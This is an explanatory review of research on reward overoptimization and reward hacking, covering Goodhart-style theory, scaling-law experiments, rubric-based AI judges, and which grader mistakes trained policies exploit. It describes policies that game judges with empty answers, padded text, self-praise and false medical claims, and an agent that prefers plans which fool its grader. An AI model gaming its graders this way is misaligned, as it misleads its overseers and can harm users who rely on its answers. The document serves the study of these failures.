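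*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, doesn't protect against extreme grader errors if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the grader overrates an output by more than x points is 1/x³. A policy could raise its average score by at least 10 points by writing outputs with an error above 1,000 points 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. It could also gain at least 10 points by writing outputs with an error above a million points once in 100,000 attempts, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Almost all of its outputs would then be the same as before, with the same true quality. If the error instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

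Kwa and colleagues call this possible outcome of training catastrophic Goodhart. The score rises without limit while true quality stays where it began. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked light-tailed, although the researchers couldn't search every possible text. An AI judge that gives ratings from 1 to 10 can't make extreme errors. But a limited scale doesn't protect against the kind of takeover in the table, which assumed scores between 0 and 10.

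Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works, and relaxing it raises true quality without limit. Independence is doubtful, however. In one of their examples, the grader judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly and errs only on middling ones, scoring some too high and others too low. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to middling outputs, and stricter selection keeps choosing them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues measured quality falling as training continued.

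Dependence between the grader's errors and output quality can also make optimization harmful rather than just useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur on low-quality outputs. As the required score rises, average quality falls toward its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the result depends on which outputs the grader gets wrong as well as on how large its errors can be.

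### Does the AI seek out the mistakes?

In best-of-n selection, the policy just writes letters, and the developer picks out the bad ones by choosing the highest score. The calculations above don't require the policy to seek or exploit the grader's mistakes, though people often describe it that way.

Alex Turner imagines a developer who wants diamonds and builds an agent that proposes plans, along with a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the agent's goal is a high prediction rather than diamonds, it will prefer a plan that fools the grader to one that works if the grader predicts more diamonds from it. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so Turner expects some of them to fool any grader that people could build. He was about 95% confident that developers would not manage to train a grader that could withstand such an agent.

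Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to do well at school. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and he can achieve this by deceiving her. The other cares about working hard. He may misjudge how to do it, but he gains nothing by fooling anyone, and he will try to avoid fooling himself. Turner thinks developers should aim for agents like the second child and give up on agents whose goal is a grader's approval.

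His argument is about what an agent wants, and he explicitly excludes the use of grades during training. Training on scores changes a policy's habits without necessarily making it want high scores, just as a person who picks the most appealing of three plans for the evening isn't trying to trick their own sense of fun.

Critics reply that the conflict remains. If the developer means one thing by "diamond" and the agent has learned to value something slightly different, the agent will find plans that are excellent by its own standard but terrible by the developer's. The developer sees the same kind of loophole, even though the agent isn't tricking anybody. Critics also ask how the second child came to care about hard work, since he might have learned to value difficulty instead and enrolled in harder and harder courses while his grades got worse. Similarly, if a developer mistakes pictures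 of diamonds for real ones and rewards an agent for making them, the agent may come to value pictures.

Turner answers that an agent can have imperfect values and still behave well, because it isn't searching for the points where those values are wrong. The critics doubt that this makes the problem smaller in general, since it depends on how wrong the values are. Their point applies directly to amortized oversight, where the policy learns from the grader's scores and can pick up the grader's mistakes as habits. Turner's distinction affects what happens next, because a policy with a bad habit will repeat it, while a policy that aims for high scores will look for new mistakes in the grader.

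Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy produces. In a run of 256,000 episodes, the length of OpenAI's 2022 run, an output that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 26 times, enough for training to act on. An output with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.03% chance of appearing even once. The exponential formula ignores this limit because it assumes that training can adjust the probability of every output, however rare.

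Training can still reach a very rare output if small changes toward it each raise the score. If a letter with two apologies scores a little higher than a letter with one, training makes two common. Letters with three then appear more often, and if those score higher again, the process continues. The policy can end up writing a dozen apologies, which it would never have done at the start, without intending to at any stage.

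*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2023, makes a similar point about the many proposals for using one AI system to train or check another. It rates a model's incentive to exploit the other system as high when that system supplies the training score, and low when the model only learns to imitate examples. It notes that the adversary exploiting that system may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights.

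The organization's own research on Go shows that plain training can find weaknesses in a very strong program. Its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A strong grader may likewise have weaknesses that a policy can learn to use. But the Go opponent was trained only to beat KataGo, whereas most policies also have a penalty or other training that pulls them back toward ordinary writing.

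A policy that deliberately searches for a grader's mistakes doesn't have to find them gradually. If it can work out that a grader gives credit for any sentence that mentions a doctor, it can write such a sentence on its first attempt, even if the starting model was very unlikely to. It could also do this with a grader that wasn't used in its training, whereas random exploration would have to find the weakness again for each new grader.

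## Do human ratings keep rising as the grader's score rises?

A grader's score nearly always rises during training, because the algorithm optimizes for it. To find out whether the outputs also improve, researchers need a separate evaluation that isn't used in training. They can pay people to rate outputs from different stages of a run, but more often they use a reference judge, which is a stronger evaluator and usually another AI model. In most of these experiments, ratings from the separate evaluation rise with the grader's score for a while and then level off or fall, though only a few of the experiments used human ratings.

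### Experiments with human raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to hired labelers' comparisons and a KL penalty that limited drift from the starting model. To see how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a series of policies, weakening the penalty to let some drift much further than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts.

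Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization against the reward model. With more optimization, their ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually, labelers tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher.

Training still improved the summaries when it stopped early enough. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

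The researchers also tried best-of-n selection, choosing from up to 2,048 summaries per post. They compared the reward models with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote. Human ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, which were fitted to human judgment.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, saw the same rise and fall in a chatbot that followed everyday instructions. They collected 10,000 human comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and optimized policies against it. As the reward model's score rose, people chose the policy's answers over those of an older OpenAI model more often at first, then less often.

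### A reward model in place of people

Collecting human ratings at every stage of dozens of training runs costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with OpenAI's six-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on contractors' rankings. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and used the large model to score the results.

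They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's average score followed two formulas closely. For best-of-n selection it was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a score of zero. The constants α and β depend on the grader. α sets how much real quality the model gains per unit of movement at first, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. Meanwhile, the smaller grader's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

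Quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero, and further optimization lowers it. Under best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and quality falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and quality falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. If training continues past that second distance, the policy is worse than it was before training.

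Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 under best-of-n selection. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 outputs. To undo the whole gain, the developer would have to pick the best of about 200 billion, which nobody would do. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

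Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

Every grader had a peak, but larger graders could be optimized further before quality began to fall. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all the graders, and β fell smoothly as the grader grew. A small drop in β moves the peak a long way. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 shifts the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises quality at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

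With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised quality and narrowed the gap between the two scores. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times did not help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study didn't give an explicit formula for the effect of data.

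Policy size made surprisingly little difference to where quality peaked. A policy with six billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers had thought a larger policy might find the grader's mistakes sooner. They tested only two sizes, both small by current standards.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as an imperfect grader's score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that errors which leave the ranking of outputs unchanged, such as adding the same amount to every score, never do harm. Quality can also fall from the start. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. One of their graders was a simple rule that checked the form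 of the answer and strongly favored refusing. When they trained a small policy with this rule, its score rose throughout training while a much larger model's rating of its outputs kept falling, ending about one point lower on a ten-point scale. With a rule that also compared answers with a reference answer, the larger model's ratings improved on average at all four policy sizes. They used a model's ratings to measure quality because they had hundreds of versions of the policy to evaluate on thousands of samples.

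### AI judges with rubrics

The pattern Gao and colleagues found for reward models also appears when an AI judge applies a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a policy on medical questions that differed from its training questions. The training judge's score and an independent reference score rose together until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had reached 72%, while the reference score had slipped below its peak. In science, the reference score dropped by 22 points.

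A gap like this can have two causes. The judge may credit answers for criteria they don't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings.

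The reference was a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel saw the same answers and rubrics as the training judge but had no influence on training. Using models from different companies made the result depend less on the quirks of any one model.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts per subject and listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by rubric value, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected four, the rate would be 40%. A credit that at least one panel member accepted didn't count as a mistake, so the researchers regard the rates as lower bounds.

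| Training judge | Medical: new credits the whole panel rejected | Science: new credits the whole panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Late in training, most of the new credit the medical policy earned from the weak judge was for things that, according to the panel, were not in its answers. The strong judge also gave credits that the panel rejected, but their share did not grow with training.

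Overall scores suffered less under the weak judge than these rates might suggest. In the medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied physicians' criteria to answers to 1,000 questions, the policy rose from 21% to 29% by step 200 and ended at 28%. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 32% and stayed there. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel under the weak judge, but their share of rejected new credits also rose by about 25 points. That agrees with the 2022 finding that policy size makes little difference to overoptimization.

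Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe how the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Training led to more mistakes of the same kinds, and the weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, in much the same proportions.

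The training judge's score did not show when the panel's score peaked. In the weak-judge runs, it was still at or near its highest at the end, long after that peak. The researchers found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows while the policy is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

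### A correct score for the wrong thing

Under the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close, and a developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that training had worked. Mahmoud and colleagues then paired the medical model's answers from before and after training on 500 prompts, and had the panel judge each pair both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models rated each answer on five qualities and overall, and they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

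| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging about 5,800 characters compared with 2,100, and contained more false claims. The extra length is an obvious defect, but a patient may be unable to spot the false claims.

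The researchers trace this to what rubrics reward. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a suggestion to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 26% to 60%.

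The imbalance arises because rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. When most of the rubric's weight is on mentioning facts, adding another relevant-sounding sentence can gain points and will rarely lose any.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run the direct test of retraining the policy with more weight on avoiding faults. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 76% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% concerns avoiding something. On the 718 questions where a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric, the judges without the rubric still favored the untrained model, but only on 407.

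A stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by about 2.3 points in the weak-judge run and 1.0 in the strong-judge run. In science, the drops were 1.7 and 0.3. The trained model came closest to a draw in the strong-judge science run, but it still won only 37.6% of the comparisons without the rubric.

### Why a grader's accuracy is a poor guide

Training a policy takes time and money, so developers usually choose a grader beforehand by its accuracy on test pairs, the share of comparisons in which it picks the output that people preferred. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, tests reward models this way on 2,985 prompts. To compare such scores with people's opinions of the finished policies, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained one language model against several reward models and put the resulting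 policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. Among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that did worse in the voting.

Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct. They had each reward model pick the best of up to 32 programs. With many of the reward models, the chosen program became less likely to work as the number of candidates grew. They say that picking the best of 32 candidates shifts outputs about as far from the starting model, in KL divergence, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does.

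*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used models in place of people to run many comparisons. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model as the true standard for the other nine, for a total of 90 pairings. The rank correlation between a grader's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The paper calls this relationship weak, which seems harsh, but graders with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality.

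In this study, testing the grader on answers from the model the developer was about to train didn't consistently improve the forecast. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs were those whose better answer ranked near the top, which makes sense because training pushes the model toward top-ranked outputs.

Benchmarks can also make the task too easy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 reward models for mathematics, where the correct answer provides an independent check. Each reward model picked the best of up to 1,024 solutions. The paper measured overoptimization as the area between the curves for the reward model's own score and the true result, divided by the area under the true curve. The mathematics pairs in RewardBench set a solution by a person against one from a version of GPT-4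 without assistant training. Scores on these pairs explained 3% or less of the variation in overoptimization among the reward models. The human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the style.

When Kim and colleagues instead compared several correct and several incorrect answers, drawn at random from many models, the scores explained 94% of the differences for one policy and 84% for another. So a carefully built test can predict how a grader will hold up, at least in mathematics. Such a test is harder to build for tasks without an answer key, such as writing letters of condolence.

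Graders that reason before scoring do well on test pairs, which is one argument for the kind of grader NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which such graders consistently beat direct-answer graders on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

### What a model cannot show about people

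Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, within the range of agreement between human graders. The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, about the same as the panel members, and the weak judge scored 76 and 75. The human labels support the finding that the weak judge is worse. They don't show whether the experts would agree with the panel or the strong judge where the two disagree, so the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may not all be mistakes. The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, and nobody checked whether the panel stayed accurate on the long answers that training produced.

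A model can agree with people on single comparisons and still be a poor substitute for them. In Dubois and colleagues' *AlpacaFarm* experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). But when GPT-4 supplied the preferences, quality didn't fall under heavy optimization as it did with human preferences. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the fall by imitating 13 different annotators and reversing a quarter of the choices at random. Real raters are inconsistent, and a reward model that learns from them probably picks up mistakes that a policy can later exploit. Gao and colleagues' labels had no such noise because the large model always chose the output it scored higher. With human labels, the peak might come sooner than in their curves.

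A reference model may also share the grader's blind spots. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 both for the graders and for the model that stood in for people, and they warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same output, the experiment won't reveal the error. Mahmoud and colleagues reduce this risk by using models from three companies, but they don't rule it out.

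People may also want something different from what a reference model rewards. For its judgments without the rubric, the panel was instructed to look for "information density" and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with errors, but ordinary readers get no such instructions. In the summarization study, length explained about a third of the larger trained policy's advantage over imitation, because labelers tended to favor longer summaries. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the trained and untrained medical models, and patients might have picked the longer answers, even with their false claims.

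Gao and colleagues point out a further limit that would apply even to a model that predicted human verdicts perfectly, which is that raters sometimes choose an output that only appears to do what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reference model that copied those raters exactly would also have given the hand a high score.

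## Which of a grader's mistakes does training actually find?

Training can reinforce only what the policy writes, so a grader's mistakes about outputs the policy never writes do no harm. If most mistakes are like this, the objection to amortized oversight is weaker than it looks in theory, where training multiplies the odds of any overrated output, however rare.

The research group EleutherAI points out that a very small chance of cheating is hard to estimate before a run because so many different texts would count as cheating.

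### How often a mistake pays

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which of a grader's mistakes a policy will exploit first. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that solved mathematics problems. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Earlier researchers had found that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of such answers, mostly empty or boilerplate.

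Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the untrained policy fitted any of the patterns, so the researchers planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained the policy to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. A given judge accepted a given pattern equally often in all three versions, so any difference between the versions came from how often the policy wrote the pattern.

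Each training step used 256 answers. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = 256 × (share of the starting policy's answers with the pattern) × (share of these that the judge wrongly accepts)

This is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern would earn per step at the start of training. In one run, the policy wrote pattern A in 2.13% of its answers and pattern B in 0.59%. The judge accepted A on 61% of test problems and B on 90%. The exposures were

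A: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

B: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

The policy began exploiting A at step 60 and never exploited B, although someone who had tested only the judge would have expected trouble from B. In another run with the same judge, the policy wrote B more often and did exploit it.

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
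| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | From step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | From step 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

These two runs come from a follow-up in which each run had only two planted patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six follow-up runs.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of them, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two. The policy exploited no pattern with an exposure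 below 1.92 in these runs. In three control runs without planted patterns, it exploited nothing.

Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take hold. This usually happened after a few hundred undeserved rewards, so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time it took.

The experiment gives another reason not to rely on a grader's accuracy. Two of the judges were versions of the same model, one with extra training in checking answers. On 1,000 ordinary answers from the policy, half of them correct, the specially trained judge was right on 97.9% and the other on 93.3%. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the other judge.

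Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already seen this with the same two judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, without planting anything. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each judge. After about 450 steps, the scores from the more accurate judge jumped, while GPT-4o, their reference judge, rated the same answers no better and later much worse. The policy had begun to write single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. The policy trained against the less accurate judge did not exploit it, although that judge also accepted about 24% of near-empty answers in a direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the flaw.

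This matters for the three control runs, which lasted only 300 steps and used a smaller policy. They show that the policy could not find the planted patterns in a short run, but the 2025 experiment shows that a policy can find patterns of this kind without help.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. With planted patterns, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

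The training algorithm's comparison between attempts at the same problem explains most of the difference. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of eight attempts, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of answers to hard problems and two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted empty answer counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for some of the gap.

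Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found something similar in *SimHack*, using programming tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes. Giving the policy easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make cheating start earlier. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems to the end of training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with the cheats.

But easy tasks don't protect against every kind of mistake. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with one billion parameters wrote short texts under a list of checkable constraints, and earned a hidden bonus whenever the text contained an arbitrary word. The word spread to half of the outputs within 38 training steps when the constraints were nearly impossible to meet together, 47 when the task was trivial, and 77 when it was moderately difficult.

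The two experiments differ in how much reward the mistake can add. An empty mathematics answer can at best earn the same reward as a correct one, so it gains little where correct answers are common. The hidden word earns a bonus on top of whatever reward the answer already gets, so when every answer meets the constraints, only the hidden word sets one answer above another. A reward model that overrates length or apologies also adds a bonus, so easy prompts offer little protection against that mistake.

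### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases, and researchers rarely know an answer's true quality, so they struggle to say when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to get around this. One AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and this score served as the measure of quality. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, and a four-billion-parameter policy trained on the total. On a sample of answers, the rubric judge's scores differed from those of two of the researchers by 0.095 on average.

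They tested four features on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering the health questions in HealthBench. For each of the eight settings, they looked for the first training step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for "clear" and "common" and took the step that came up most often. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight.

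| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Praise of its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Praise of its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing remarks | None | |
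| Health | Rigid layout | None | |

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. They explain it by the odds ratio in the last column, which compares how common the feature was among good and bad answers in the first 60 steps. Suppose 20% of good answers and 33% of bad ones praise themselves. The odds are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 2, so the ratio is about 0.5. Training for quality then discourages self-praise while the bonus encourages it, so self-praise takes longer to spread. When the ratio is near 1, the feature can spread along with good answers. The pattern in the table is fairly clear, but it comes from six runs.

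Exploitability is how fast a feature spreads after the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the rigid layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%. A policy can't quickly exploit a preference for something it has trouble writing, and the untrained policy produced the layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

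Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words in health answers from step 91 to step 70, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the onset to step 133. Changing the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the layout spread.

The biases that training took longest to find did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. With the bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1, lower than before training. The bonuses for closing remarks and particular words led to scores of 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above where it began. Self-praise also gave the worst result on the instruction task. It emerged only after the first few hundred steps, so a developer who stopped watching by then would have missed it.

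### How far rarity protects

Lyu and colleagues' results partly support the defenders of graders, because training never finds many of a judge's flaws. Better judges also have fewer of the known flaws. One recent open judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Its highest exposure was below 0.17, so the researchers did not train against it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models from the Qwen family, which Lyu and colleagues also used, learned to cheat on programming tasks very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to cheat.

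But a mistake with low exposure at the start of training may still take hold later. In Prime Intellect's experiments with stories about an ancient forest, the rarest rewarded word appeared in 0.16% of the untrained model's outputs. With batches of 128, that is about 0.2 appearances per step, roughly a tenth of 1.92, the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a pattern take hold. After 100 steps the word was in 47.7% of outputs. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues did, so each reward probably changed the model much more. The exposure at which a mistake takes hold therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer can't apply the 1.92 figure to another run.

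The fastest pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs took hold after 234 undeserved rewards. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, the policy would need to write roughly 2.2 million answers to earn that many, even if the judge accepted every one. Their runs had 76,800 answers, but a run of ten million would pass 2.2 million early. The pattern might still die out before then, since training for correct answers works against it.

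Exposure predicts only which mistake the policy exploits first. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. Three of these were follow-up runs, in which the second pattern started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 and replaced the first by step 300. While most answers are honest attempts, the pattern that earns the most rewards spreads. Once that pattern makes up most of the group, the average reward rises toward that pattern's reward, and only an answer that the judge accepts even more often can still spread.

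Blocking the first pattern didn't help much either. The researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited. Each time, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The rest of the training setup also affects how soon cheating takes over. Deng and colleagues measured the step at which half of the answers cheated in 325 runs on programming tasks, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. A policy that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that had cheated less. Letting the policy make more attempts at each problem could make it reach that point sooner, because a rare cheat then has more chances to appear and earn a reward. Deng and colleagues also nearly doubled the number of steps before cheating took over by changing the order of the problems,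 using a simulator to compare candidate orders.

The effect of stronger policies is less clear. Prime Intellect's three-billion-parameter model took up the hidden word slightly more slowly than its one-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could still improve at the real task. But Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. A policy that can reason about its grader may also write an answer it would almost never have produced by chance, and measuring the starting policy would not reveal that risk.

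Exposure probably rises most directly through reused outputs, because developers often train a new model to imitate an older one. If the older model has learned to exploit a grader, training on its outputs does by accident what Lyu and colleagues did on purpose. They cite an experiment in which making about 1% of the imitation data cheating examples was enough for cheating to return during reinforcement learning.

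Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, the company was producing training environments, each a task with its own scoring, faster than its systems could check them. Reward hacks and faulty setups began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some for reward hacking and others because they were broken or misconfigured. Not all of these environments used AI judges, so the figure doesn't measure how often judges fail, but it suggests that policies at the largest scale find many grading mistakes.

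### Would a reader have noticed?

Anyone who read the exploited answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiment would have objected to them. Some judges even accepted empty answers on most of the mathematics problems. This suggests that a grader fitted to human standards can still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Human review would have worked because the defects were both obvious and common. When a pattern first counted as exploited, it made up at least 5% of test answers, so someone who read 60 random answers would have had about a 95% chance of seeing an example of it.

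However, the experiments favor visible mistakes. Lyu and colleagues could count only the 14 patterns that their detection rules covered, and they warn that larger policies may find others. A policy that learned to get a plausible error past the judge would not have been counted as exploitation.

The features in CHERRL are harder to spot, because a health answer that ends warmly or contains a particular phrase looks normal. Wang and colleagues had five of the paper's authors read 120 answers, 30 from each of four runs, taken from before, around and after the onset. The readers saw the question, the answer and a definition of the rewarded feature, but not the score or the training step. They marked the feature as absent, weak or dominant. All five gave the same mark to 85 answers (71%), and at least four agreed on 101 (84%).

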